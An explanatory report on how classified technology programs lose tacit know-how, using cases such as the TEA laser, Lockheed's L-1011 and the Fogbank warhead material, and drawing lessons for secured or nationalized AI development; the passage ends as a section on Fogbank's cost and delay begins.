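# Institutional knowledge loss in classified technology programs and its lessons for secured AI development

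## What tacit knowledge and compartmentalization are

Organizational forgetting is the loss over time of an organization's ability to do what it once did. In secret technology programs, states have sometimes kept the design, the plant and the files for a product and still been unable to make it. The United States had this problem with Fogbank, a warhead material that its weapons complex had to relearn how to produce.

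In 1952 the US government decided to set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore. Its designers had access to everything that the first, Los Alamos, had put on paper, but their first two tests failed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis attributes the failures to inexperience, but adds that the designers wanted to build devices completely different from those of Los Alamos, using novel materials and techniques. It is therefore hard to say how much inexperience contributed. Sociologists of science have found clearer evidence of tacit knowledge in cheaper, less secret devices.

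### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is recorded in words, numbers, drawings or code, so others can copy it without its author. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that people acquire by doing and that nobody has fully written down, perhaps because nobody could. In *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays that includes a chapter on tacit knowledge written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie uses cycling as an everyday example. Most people can ride a bicycle but would find it impossible to put into words how they do it. They teach children by demonstration, and the children learn slowly, with many mistakes.

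Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-20th century with a political purpose. Dennis explains that Polanyi opposed state planning of science and believed that a state could never possess knowledge this personal. Later scholars have found the concept useful whatever they think of his politics. Polanyi also knew industry at first hand and co-owned several patents. *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) quotes his remark that even steelmaking and cloth manufacture involve "a measure of unspecifiable know-how", on which the efficiency of the work and the quality of the product depend.

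The two sorts of knowledge differ in how they die. Explicit knowledge is safe, MacKenzie argues, if enough people store enough copies of it; short of a social catastrophe it cannot disappear. Tacit skill decays without practice, and it may die out if no new generation learns it from the old. People can recover it afterwards, but they have no sufficient set of instructions to follow, so the second acquisition may be as slow as the first. (MacKenzie and Spinardi drew from this the claim that nuclear weapons could, in a sense, be "uninvented".)

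The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge also moves. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine for this. Dennis observes that engineers built much of the skill into the hardware, and that users today have to learn how to run it. How much of a technology is tacit therefore depends on the period and the laboratory.

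### The TEA laser study

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by running them at higher pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory succeeded early in 1968 with what became known as the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, and the work stayed classified for two years. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows British scientists' attempts to build their own after the announcement in 1970. The equipment might cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was easy to recognize because the copy had to work.

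In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers. He interviewed their members at length, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had taken part in passing on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. Of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer stay. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A *holder* is a person who can perform or teach a given piece of critical know-how, so someone with a complete set of notes but no experience does not qualify.

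Part of the trouble was deliberate secrecy. The universities felt they were competing, and some scientists tried to appear open by answering visitors' questions while volunteering nothing. But builders also left things out because they did not know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group found the work impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had complete success with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, as did an American group with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

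Collins did not claim that written instructions could never be enough. He had picked a new experimental field, where scientists had not absorbed the tacit knowledge as students, and he thought it probably suited his argument unusually well. Laboratories could also reinvent the knowledge. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser. Contact with someone who already had the knowledge mostly saved time and failed attempts.

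Dennis makes much the same estimate for nuclear programs. He expects a lack of tacit knowledge to cause early failures, extra cost and delay, but seldom to stop the work. A case in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) fits that estimate. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for their enrichment machines, but they lost a number of machines because the assembly staff did not know a simple handling precaution. Finding the cause by trial and error probably took them some weeks.

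### Three kinds of loss

People who speak of "lost" know-how may mean any of three situations, which call for different repairs.

**Knowledge that nobody wrote down.** This goes when its last holder goes. Gibson (2026), in *Transforming learning*, an article from Los Alamos, quotes Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who directed nuclear tests there. Staff in his day were too busy to record what they knew; it "went from one brain to another", he said, and a lot of it is gone. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, sorted the things that experts fail to pass on in writing into five groups:

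- *Concealed knowledge*: the expert keeps back a trick of the trade, or a journal has no room for it.
- *Mismatched salience*: expert and learner attend to different details, so the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not know to ask.
- *Ostensive knowledge*: pointing, showing or feeling conveys what words and pictures cannot.
- *Unrecognized knowledge*: the expert does something that matters without realizing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit.
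- *Uncognized knowledge*: people do something without knowing how, as they do when they form sentences in their native language.

A willing expert can write down what he once concealed, but knowledge he doesn't realize he has is much harder to collect by asking him. Collins later argued that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person in it, a view Taber (2013) summarized in a review of Collins's 2010 book. If Collins is right, an organization that breaks up a group of experts could lose knowledge even if it retains several of them.

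**Some knowledge was written down but can no longer be found.** MacKenzie's assurance about explicit knowledge holds only for records that many people keep. Secret documents exist in few copies, in places that few people may search. Knowledge can also be lost while the documents survive. Jocelyn Widmer, who leads a training initiative at Los Alamos, found that the laboratory had a great deal of teaching material on weapons but no robust way of delivering it, especially on the classified side. Her team gathered what newcomers to one warhead program needed into a single online package, and Gibson reports the team's estimate that this saves each newcomer 55 hours of searching. A better index can fix this kind of loss if the document still exists.

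Knowledge can survive on paper when nobody who remains can interpret it. The sapphire measurements in Collins's 2001 study come close to this. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals kept ringing for an extraordinarily long time. It reported a quality factor, a measure of how slowly the vibration dies away, of up to 400 million. Nobody in the West had got above about 50 million. The group's book, available in English since 1985, mentioned that a film of grease where the supporting thread met the crystal was important, and a diagram showed the crystal hanging from a very short thread. A reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic.

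Physicists at Glasgow University used long suspensions of steel piano wire and a different grease, and their measurements kept falling short. They visited Moscow for a week in 1998, and a Moscow scientist then worked beside them in Glasgow, once that year and again in 1999. From him they learned how short the thread should be and roughly how much grease was enough. They also learned patience, because he would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result. In June 1999 they measured a value above 100 million. An Australian group briefly reported its own replication the next month, so a visit from Moscow was not the only way to replicate the result. Two of the points that Glasgow needed had already been in print for 14 years. Collins noticed that the text could state the principle and its importance, but had no exact language for the degree of care the work required.

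An organization in this last position can have a complete archive and believe it has lost nothing. It discovers the loss when it attempts *reconstitution*, rebuilding a capability after production or practice has stopped.

### Classification, clearance, need to know and compartments

Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, which makes it an offence to share the information with unauthorized people. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set out three levels based on the damage to national security that officials would expect from a disclosure. *Confidential* means damage, *Secret* means serious damage and *Top Secret* means exceptionally grave damage. Information about the design of nuclear weapons comes under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, and is classified as soon as somebody produces it, without an official's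 decision. Officials also classify a good deal of information that does not need protection. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, calls the practice rampant.

A *clearance* is a government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust a person with secrets up to a given level. To see a particular file, the person must also have a *need to know*, meaning that their task requires the information. Whoever controls the information usually makes that judgment, so two people with identical clearances may get different answers to the same request.

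A *compartment* is a stricter control that limits a body of secret information to a named list of people. New members receive a briefing and sign an agreement before joining the list, and they come off it when they leave the work. American intelligence agencies use compartments to protect their sources and methods, and the Defense Department uses a similar arrangement, called the special access program, for some of its weapons and operations. The names of some programs are also secret. Two engineers with Top Secret clearances can work in the same corridor for years without either being allowed to know what the other does.

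Compartmentalization divides a whole program along these lines. An imaginary project might have forty staff in four compartments of ten, and three managers who may enter all four. Everyone has the same clearance. If a fault in one team's product is caused by another team's work, only the three managers can see both halves of the problem.

Under these rules, recruits also cannot begin classified training until they have their clearance. Universities teach nuclear physics and engineering, but the specifics of how weapons work and how they are designed and certified stay inside secure sites. Gibson describes an engineer who came to Los Alamos with some nuclear background from the Navy but no experience of weapon design.

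### Secured AI projects and nationalization

Most advanced AI systems come from private companies, which already restrict access to their most valuable material. This includes the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it. A *secured AI project*, whoever owns it, goes further by developing AI under state-grade secrecy, with vetted staff, compartments and isolated facilities. *Nationalization* means government ownership or direct control of AI development, as distinct from regulation or contracts.

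Secrecy and ownership can vary separately. A company could run a secured project under contract and remain entirely private, and a government could own an AI institute that publishes everything it does. Several arrangements fall between a private laboratory with tight internal access and a government-run program.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who decides which staff have access | Secured project? | Nationalized? |
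|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory with tight internal access | Company | Company | No | No |
| Private laboratory that shows models to the government before release | Company | Company | No | No |
| Private laboratory under a secret government contract | Company | Company, within government clearance rules | Yes | No |
| Government-owned laboratory that a contractor runs | Government | Contractor, within government clearance rules | Yes, if it works in secret | Yes |
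| Government agency with its own staff | Government | Government | Yes, if it works in secret | Yes |

Los Alamos and Livermore are long-standing examples of the government-owned, contractor-run arrangement, though AI is only part of their work.

American policy in mid-2026 left AI companies in private hands. In June President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to working collaboratively with the private sector. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta,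 2026) describes a presidential memo from the same month that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to protect the most advanced models, and the data centers that run them, against foreign adversaries. Such protection can bring some of the habits of a secured project into a company that the government neither owns nor runs.

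## How know-how decays and what secrecy adds

Organizations lose know-how even without secrecy. Economists have studied this mostly in shipyards and aircraft factories, where the hours of labour per unit show how well the workforce knows the job. Their estimates range from no loss to the loss of nearly everything within a year. Secrecy speeds up the loss, mainly by limiting how many people hold each piece of know-how.

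### The forgetting model

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft factories needed less labour and material for each plane as they built more of them. Engineers came to speak of a "20 percent learning curve", on which the inputs per plane fall by 20 percent whenever cumulative output doubles. On this curve, a plane built twenty years ago adds as much to present skill as one built last month. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard finds this hard to believe in Boeing's case, since few of the people who built its 747s in the early 1970s were likely to be there in the 1990s.

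Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed the curve in 1990 so that experience could wear away:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

- K(t) is the organization's stock of experience at the end of period t, counted in units of output such as ships or planes.
- λ is the *retention rate*, the share of accumulated experience that still counts after one period. It lies between 0 and 1.
- q(t) is the number of units that the organization makes in period t.

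If λ is 1, nothing fades and K is simply everything the factory has ever built, as on Wright's curve. A second equation links experience to cost:

c(t) = A × K(t−1)^(−b)

Here c(t) is the labour that one unit takes, A is the labour it would take with one unit of experience, and b measures how strongly experience reduces that labour. Doubling K cuts the labour per unit by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). With b at 0.63, Benkard's estimate for an airliner, the cut is about 35 percent.

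When production stops, q(t) is zero and K is multiplied by λ every period. Suppose λ is 0.96 a month. After an idle year, the factory has about 61 percent of its experience left (0.96^12). With b at 0.63, that loss would raise the labour for the next unit by about 36 percent. Half the experience is gone after 17 months, and less than 1 percent is left after ten years (0.96^120).

The model also limits how much experience a factory can accumulate while production continues. At a steady output of q a month, K levels off at q/(1−λ), because each month's work then only replaces the experience lost. For λ = 0.96, the limit is 25 months' worth of output. A factory that has run for thirty years therefore has hardly more experience than one that has run for ten, and halving the production rate eventually halves the stock of experience.

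### Estimates from wartime shipyards

During the Second World War, American yards mass-produced Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. Economists can compare the yards because many built nearly the same ship at the same time. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple used monthly records to model each yard's output from its labour hours, building berths and stock of experience. They estimated λ together with the model's other terms and found that it was about 0.75 a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep about 3 percent of its experience.

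Later work on the same ships has lowered this figure. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used contemporary records from the National Archives, which earlier studies had lacked, to add data on the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of the vessels. The estimated rate of learning depended on whether he counted the equipment, and the yards had gained part of their speed by building worse ships. Labour hours in wartime yards were therefore a less reliable measure of know-how than they had seemed.

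*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) controlled for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to a less familiar vessel needs more hours to build it, which may look like forgetting. Thompson's estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

The blog essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge. Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate of knowledge loss at 3 to 6 percent a month, compared with 15 to 25 percent in the 1990 study. He says an idle yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6 percent, but at 3 percent it would take almost two years. These figures are second-hand, and Thompson's own summary is consistent with no forgetting at all.

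### The Lockheed L-1011

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, with output swinging between 4 and 42 planes a year. These swings make the program useful for studying forgetting. When production is steady, a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting may fit a factory's records as well as a 25 percent rate with some forgetting. Researchers can tell the two apart only when production is uneven.

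Benkard obtained Lockheed's direct labour hours for 238 of the planes. The hours fell steadily to a low of 226,000 for plane 112, about a sixth of what the first plane had taken. They then rose to a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980, when output was also rising. Wright's curve fits the planes up to number 112 very well but fails on the full series.

He fitted the forgetting model instead, but also let experience carry over only partly between the older versions of the L-1011 and the L-1011-500, a version with a shorter fuselage that Lockheed had introduced in 1978. A company sets its prices and production rate partly according to how well the line is running, so output may be a result of productivity as well as a cause. He therefore used influences that Lockheed could not control, such as world income and the prices of oil and aluminium, to identify changes in output that productivity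 had not caused.

The best-fitting monthly retention rate, λ, was 0.96 (standard error 0.003). Adding forgetting to the model explained more than three-quarters of the variation that Wright's curve had not. Only about 70 percent of experience carried over between the two versions of the L-1011, although the same plants made both on the same line. The first L-1011-500 took roughly 25 percent more labour than an older version would have taken at that point.

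Lockheed lost know-how quickly, and Benkard attributes part of the loss to a union contract. Under its "bumping" rules, senior workers could claim better jobs that opened up, and in a layoff they could displace junior workers, who displaced others in turn. One opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn afresh. Their skill at their old tasks was no longer used, but a head count would not have shown this loss because they were still Lockheed employees. Benkard could not tell from his data how much of the loss came from these moves and from departures, and how much from individuals getting rusty.

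Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports a challenge by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner for McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. The three looked at costs around strikes at the two companies. During a strike, supervisors and managers take the workers' places on the line and keep in practice. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then soon returned to their usual level.

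The three also built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages and the grounding of aircraft already in service. Groundings can lead airlines to demand parts from unfinished planes. The model closely matched the MD-80's costs and explained why they rose when orders picked up, without assuming any forgetting. In the L-1011 data, these factors reduced the role of forgetting but did not eliminate it.

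The dispute over the L-1011 is largely about parts shortages. Benkard had tested the effect of the 1977 strike in several ways and found that it explained almost nothing. Kleiner and his colleagues had no Lockheed data on shortages and used a proxy, so their case is stronger for the MD-80 than for the L-1011. Their strike evidence also concerns a mild interruption, since strikers return after weeks or months to a plant that managers have kept running, whereas the staff of a closed plant disperse.

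| Estimate | Monthly λ | Experience left after one idle year | After ten idle years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | about 0.75 | 3% | practically none |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, as Hidalgo summarizes him | 0.94 to 0.97 | 48% to 69% | 0.1% to 3% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, if forgetting is zero | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 0.96 | 61% | 0.7% |

The last two columns apply each λ to a complete stop, which is harsher than most of what these factories went through.

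### Rusty workers and departed workers

An organization can lose experience because its members' skills fade or because they leave. Distinguishing these causes requires records of individuals, not just company totals. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses data on ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, which link each run's performance to a particular paramedic.

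They gave λ a narrower meaning, the share of experience retained by a worker who stays. A second rate, γ, is the share of a departed worker's experience that the firm still benefits from, for instance because colleagues picked up the worker's habits. If new recruits learn as much from each job as veterans do, the total loss per period is proportional to 1 − γ. Of this, 1 − λ comes from skill decay and λ − γ from turnover. Turnover caused twice as much loss as skill decay. In a hypothetical firm with that ratio, if workers who stay keep 96 percent of their experience each period, the firm keeps 88 percent of the experience of those who leave.

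The remedies differ and can conflict. Better pay or safer conditions keep people from leaving, while refresher training and shorter idle spells keep them in practice. David and Brachet mention flexible scheduling, which may persuade paramedics to stay but also lets them go longer without a run. They also expect poor records to make both problems worse, because veterans have nothing to refresh their memories with and newcomers have no common body of knowledge to draw on.

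How much an individual forgets appears fairly predictable. In a laboratory experiment for *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) paid people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical apparatus, and had them return up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the time they had been away explained 71 percent of the variation in how much they forgot. How quickly they had learned made no difference.

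This evidence comes mostly from tasks that people repeat in a fixed order, where David and Brachet note that skill decay is most pronounced. Design work may behave differently. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* followed an architectural engineering firm's projects over seven years and found a clear learning curve with virtually no depreciation. Benkard also did not expect forgetting to matter in every industry. When he wrote, researchers had documented it only in aircraft production, shipbuilding and service franchises, all labour-intensive and with high turnover. A secret program employs machinists and technicians as well as designers, so one value of λ is unlikely to suit all of them.

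### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for records. In it, a factory with excellent files and one with none differ only in λ. Because λ is estimated from past output, the estimate does not show how valuable better files would be. The kind of record may matter too. In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue that traditional rule-based software slows the loss of knowledge by acting as a stable store, while machine learning systems create new risks because their predictions depend on historical data.

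The formula also omits rehiring, so if a plant reopens and half the old crew return, they count as new workers. Benkard suggests that companies have some control over λ, because they could keep underused workers through a slump or arrange to rehire them afterwards.

A plant that restarts after ten years may have better machine tools and measuring instruments than it had when it closed, and so need less of the old skill. But new equipment can also make surviving experience worthless, in which case losing the veterans harms the firm less than it otherwise would.

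These omissions matter most over long gaps in production. A factory that built 20 planes a year with λ at 0.96 would level off at about 42 planes' worth of experience. After ten idle years, the formula would leave it with about 0.3 of a plane's worth, less than the one unit that Benkard's calculation gives a complete beginner. The next plane would then take about twice as much labour as the first. That is implausible, because a company with the drawings, the tooling and a finished plane to look at is surely better off than it was before it had built any. Benkard estimated λ from a production line that slowed down and sped up but never closed for a decade, so the ten-year figure extrapolates far beyond his data.

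The model estimates the extra hours that an out-of-practice organization needs, and it assumes that with enough hours the product will come out right. This is true for some steps, but others either succeed or fail. If the only person who could do one of those has left, extra labour may produce nothing usable until somebody rediscovers how to do it.

### The arithmetic of holders and leaks

Compartments make this abrupt kind of loss more likely because they restrict who may acquire the knowledge. A small calculation, using illustrative numbers that come from no real program, gives an idea of the size of the effect.

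Suppose a compartment's know-how is held by n people, each of whom leaves during some planning period with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them leave is p^n, which is 9 percent for two holders and p = 0.3. A manager might find that tolerable for one compartment, but if the product needs know-how from 20 such compartments, the chance of losing every holder in at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.09)^20, or about 85 percent. With five holders in each compartment, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

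Every extra holder could leak the secret. If each of N people leaks with probability q during the same period, again independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1−q)^N. (This q is unrelated to the output q(t) in the forgetting model.) The table compares the two risks for two guesses at q.

| Holders in each of 20 compartments | People in all (N) | Chance of losing at least one compartment | Chance of a leak if q = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if q = 1% |
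|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 99.9% | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 40 | 85% | 4% | 33% |
| 3 | 60 | 42% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 | 80 | 15% | 8% | 55% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 10% | 63% |

*Illustrative figures, with p = 0.3.*

Going from two holders to four cuts the risk of loss by 70 percentage points. If q is 0.1 percent, this adds about 4 points of leak risk, which looks worthwhile. If q is 1 percent, it adds 22 points, and the choice depends on whether a loss or a leak would be worse. A program may be able to rebuild lost know-how at some expense, but it cannot take back a leaked secret. However, a leaker who belongs to a single compartment can betray only that compartment, while the loss of one necessary compartment can stop the whole product.

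A program could also teach its existing staff more instead of hiring. If each of forty people learned the work of two or three compartments, each of the 20 compartments could have five holders. The chance of losing a compartment would still be no more than about 5 percent, and the chance that somebody leaks would remain the same as before for forty people. But each leak would expose more, and need-to-know rules exist to prevent this kind of sharing.

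The value of p depends heavily on the planning period. If a new holder takes a year to train and managers replace every departure promptly, p should cover about one year and will be small. If nobody notices that a compartment is down to its last member, p has to cover the whole time until somebody does. Compartments can make such neglect easier, because few people outside the list can count who is left.

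The weakest assumption is that people leave independently. People in one compartment often joined in the same years and reach retirement together, and they all depend on the same budget. In the extreme case, a whole plant closes. Suppose all 20 compartments work at one site, and there is a 10 percent chance that the government closes it and the staff scatter. The risk of losing at least one compartment becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × (the risk without a closure). With five holders in each compartment, that is about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent if departures are independent. With fifty in each, it is still 10 percent. Once several people know the work, adding colleagues at the same site hardly helps. Reducing the risk further requires a holder who is elsewhere or whom the program can call back. Fogbank's makers had to deal with the results of such a closure.

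### Other ways in which secrecy can weaken know-how

Secrecy can also leave fewer and poorer records. A note about a secret process is itself secret, so its author has to mark it, lock it up and account for the copies, which gives a busy technician a reason not to write it. Few people read the notes he does write, so they get few corrections. By David and Brachet's reasoning, poor records should then speed up both skill decay and the damage from turnover.

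In open science, people outside the organization that made a discovery also have the know-how, so it can survive if that organization loses it. In the 1930s the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence and his group published many papers on their cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but Dennis notes that other builders often failed unless they had one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve hired a Berkeley graduate for the machine he planned in Washington. As these students moved to other laboratories, they spread the skill, so it no longer depended on one group in California.

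Secret programs stop most of this traffic. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from its American sources, so its own program had to work out much of the practice again. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original project. Dennis describes both programs as reinventing the tacit knowledge rather than receiving it. The United States had not lost this knowledge, but if it had, secrecy would have kept it from counting on a friendly foreign laboratory to help recover it.

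Secrecy also makes it harder to search for existing solutions. An engineer whose process starts to fail might find that another team fixed the same fault years earlier, if she could look through its files or describe the symptom to its members. Under need-to-know rules, though, she can hardly ask for a document she does not know exists.

Suppliers can be even worse off if they don't know what a part is for. A contractor who knows can warn the customer before changing a material or a cleaning step. A contractor who has only the written specification may make a change that meets every requirement but ruins the part, because the specification omits something its writers had never needed to state. People can also be more exact than necessary, as Collins's laser builders were with their electrodes. Such errors can happen without secrecy, and engineers who returned to the F-1 rocket engine found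 gaps in unclassified records. But secrecy makes it harder to ask the question that would prevent these errors.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project offers a partial test, because it ran strict and loose compartments at the same time. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project from 1942, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He also thought it helped the work by keeping scientists to their own tasks. Some of the scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, complained that it slowed them down by keeping apart people who needed to compare ideas.

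At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, got looser rules. He held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about problems across the laboratory. Groves disliked it as a security risk but let it continue. The laboratory was still closed to outsiders. It stood behind fences on an isolated plateau, and censors read its mail. In the arithmetic above, it was closer to one large compartment with many holders than to many small ones.

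Los Alamos had a serious leak. Klaus Fuchs, who worked there as a member of the British mission, passed what he learned to the Soviet Union. It is hard to judge how much information tighter internal rules would have kept from him, because he worked on central problems of the design and would have needed access to them under almost any rules.

Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where tens of thousands of people worked to produce enriched uranium, was much more strictly compartmentalized. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described a safety problem there. Emilio Segrè, a colleague from Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw workers storing and handling the material in ways that could have led to a dangerous accident. The workers did not know what they were making and had not been told of the hazard. Senior officers knew more but did not understand how the danger depended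 on storage conditions. Feynman went to inspect the plant. Oppenheimer had told him that if anyone objected to his explaining the physics, he should say that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety. The officers let him explain it, and the engineers changed their plans.

This is good evidence that secrecy restricts the search for knowledge and that instructions without reasons are dangerous. People at another site of the same project had the knowledge and had written it down. The workers could not have asked for it because they did not know there was anything to ask. They learned it when an outsider visited.

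Feynman also told a story about young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. At first they didn't know what the calculations were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission to tell them. They began to invent better procedures and to work nights unasked, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman attributed most of the improvement to their learning the purpose of the work. But this is one participant's recollection after thirty years, and the group would have become faster with practice anyway, so the ninefold increase in problems per month overstates how much secrecy had slowed them.

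None of these episodes involved forgetting. The Oak Ridge workers, for example, had never been told about the hazard. The project lasted about three years under Groves, its work was urgent and well funded, and few of its specialists had reason to leave before the end. Under those conditions, even badly designed compartments could keep the people who held the knowledge. The project's success is therefore weak evidence that compartments are harmless over several decades, when people retire and production pauses.

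### Wartime patent secrecy orders

*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, examines a much larger set of secrets: about 11,000 patent applications that the American government put under secrecy orders during the Second World War. An order stopped the examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. Officials used the orders most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and withdrew nearly all of them at the end of the war. Because the orders covered only some inventions and technical fields, Gross could compare what later happened to those with and without orders.

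The secrecy orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. But firms that received the orders moved their later patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift outlasted the war. Secrecy also held back the commercial use of the inventions and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them.

The study supports the claim that secrecy prevents outside replication, and it draws on far more cases than the Manhattan Project provides. If fewer people build on an invention, fewer people outside the original firm acquire the practical skill that goes with it. The firm itself could also lose know-how by moving to other fields. In the forgetting model, a firm that stops working in a field has a q(t) of zero there, and its old experience fades at a rate set by λ.

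Gross did not measure that last step. His evidence comes from patents and the use of inventions, so it cannot show whether the inventors or their employers later lost the ability to make what they had once made. A patent application is also explicit knowledge, so an office can withhold it for five years and then publish it intact. The secrecy orders he studied lasted a few years and covered single inventions, while a weapons program may keep a whole production process secret for decades.

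## Fogbank, a warhead material the United States had to relearn

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, does not say what the material is or what it does. The government made it in the 1980s, closed the plant, and decided in 2000 that it needed more. It did not have a working process again until 2008.

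Much of the public record comes from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the unclassified summary of a secret report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The summary covers schedules, money and management. The technical explanation comes from "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article that Los Alamos published the same year in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*.

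### Production, closure and restart

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank for the W76, a warhead carried on the Navy's Trident submarines. The production line shut down after Cold War production ended. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* places the closure after the last W76 in 1989, while GAO says the facilities stopped operating in the 1990s. Workers later dismantled them, leaving only a pilot plant that had made small quantities for tests. At the time, nobody was planning to refurbish the W76.

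That changed in 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and, with that, stopped developing new, untested designs. In 1996 the Energy Department, which includes NNSA, set out to extend the lives of existing warheads by 20 to 30 years. The W76 program began in 2000, and NNSA listed Fogbank among the program's highest risks. The material was difficult to make, the people who made it in the 1980s had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left.

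The new team reconstructed the process from those records. The new building it needed to meet modern health and safety requirements opened about a year late. In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the weapons laboratories and plants, but they could not fix the problems in time.

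NNSA later said it had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. That August, Y-12 finished its first set of refurbished W76 parts after a delay of more than a year. Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) noted that officials still would not confirm any trouble with Fogbank. GAO dates the first refurbished warhead to September 2008.

### The missing impurity

The new plant had made Fogbank too pure. The fault developed in this order:

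1. In the original process, workers purified a starting material, but some of one impurity remained.
2. The impurity slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody knew this, so nobody had written it down, tested for it or controlled it.
3. The new plant used a modern cleaning process, which removed more of the impurity.
4. Staff then carried out the later step on cleaner material, and the final product was worse.
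5. Investigators traced the bad batches back to the missing impurity and established how much of it the process needed. Workers now add it in a separate step and monitor the amount.

The original scientists had noted similar production failures, so they probably never fully controlled the process either. They made Fogbank without knowing everything that made it work. The second team knew which impurity mattered and how much of it to use, so they understood the process better than the people who invented it.

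Even a complete set of the old records would have left out the cause, because nobody had thought of the impurity as an ingredient. The records would have described the purification and the later step correctly, and anyone reading them would have had good reason to regard a cleaner starting material as an improvement.

Keeping the veterans might not have solved the problem either. The case resembles Collins's unrecognized knowledge, except that working beside an expert would not have been enough to pass it on. A newcomer who copied the original operators exactly would still have failed if the starting material had gone through the new cleaning process. A veteran could not have named the impurity, but might have objected to changing a step that worked or noticed sooner that the material was behaving oddly.

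Better records could still have shortened the search. If Y-12 had kept routine analyses or samples of the old starting material, investigators could have compared them with the new. Microsoft (2016), in a column for software developers, used Fogbank to argue that even a major investment in documentation cannot catch everything. The impurity supports that claim, but Fogbank is a poor argument against keeping records, because the team rebuilt most of a difficult process from thin records with hardly any of the original staff to ask.

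The forgetting model does not cover this kind of failure, because until somebody identified the impurity, extra hours at the later step would only have produced more bad material.

### Cost and delay

NNSA's dates slipped by about a year at each stage.

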